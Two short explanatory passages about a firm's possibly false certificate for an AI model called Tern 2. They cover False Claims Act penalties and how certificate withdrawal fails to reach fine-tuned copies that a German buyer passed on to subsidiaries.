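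The false certificate is a separate offence if the firm knew it was false. Under the American False Claims Act, a company that knowingly or recklessly deceives the government to get paid owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. If the agency had paid $1 million and a court counted the whole price as a loss, the firm would owe at least $3 million. The government could also bar it from all federal contracts, usually for up to three years. An honest clerical error would not break this law, so the case could depend on when the engineers told the manager about the new base.

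Customers who rent Tern 2 lose it as soon as the host stops the service. The agency and some of the German buyers have their own copies, which will keep working until someone deletes them. One German buyer has already fine-tuned its copy and passed the result to two subsidiaries. Those models have new hashes that are not on any list of withdrawn certificates, so the subsidiaries will learn about the problem only if the buyer kept a record of what it sent them.
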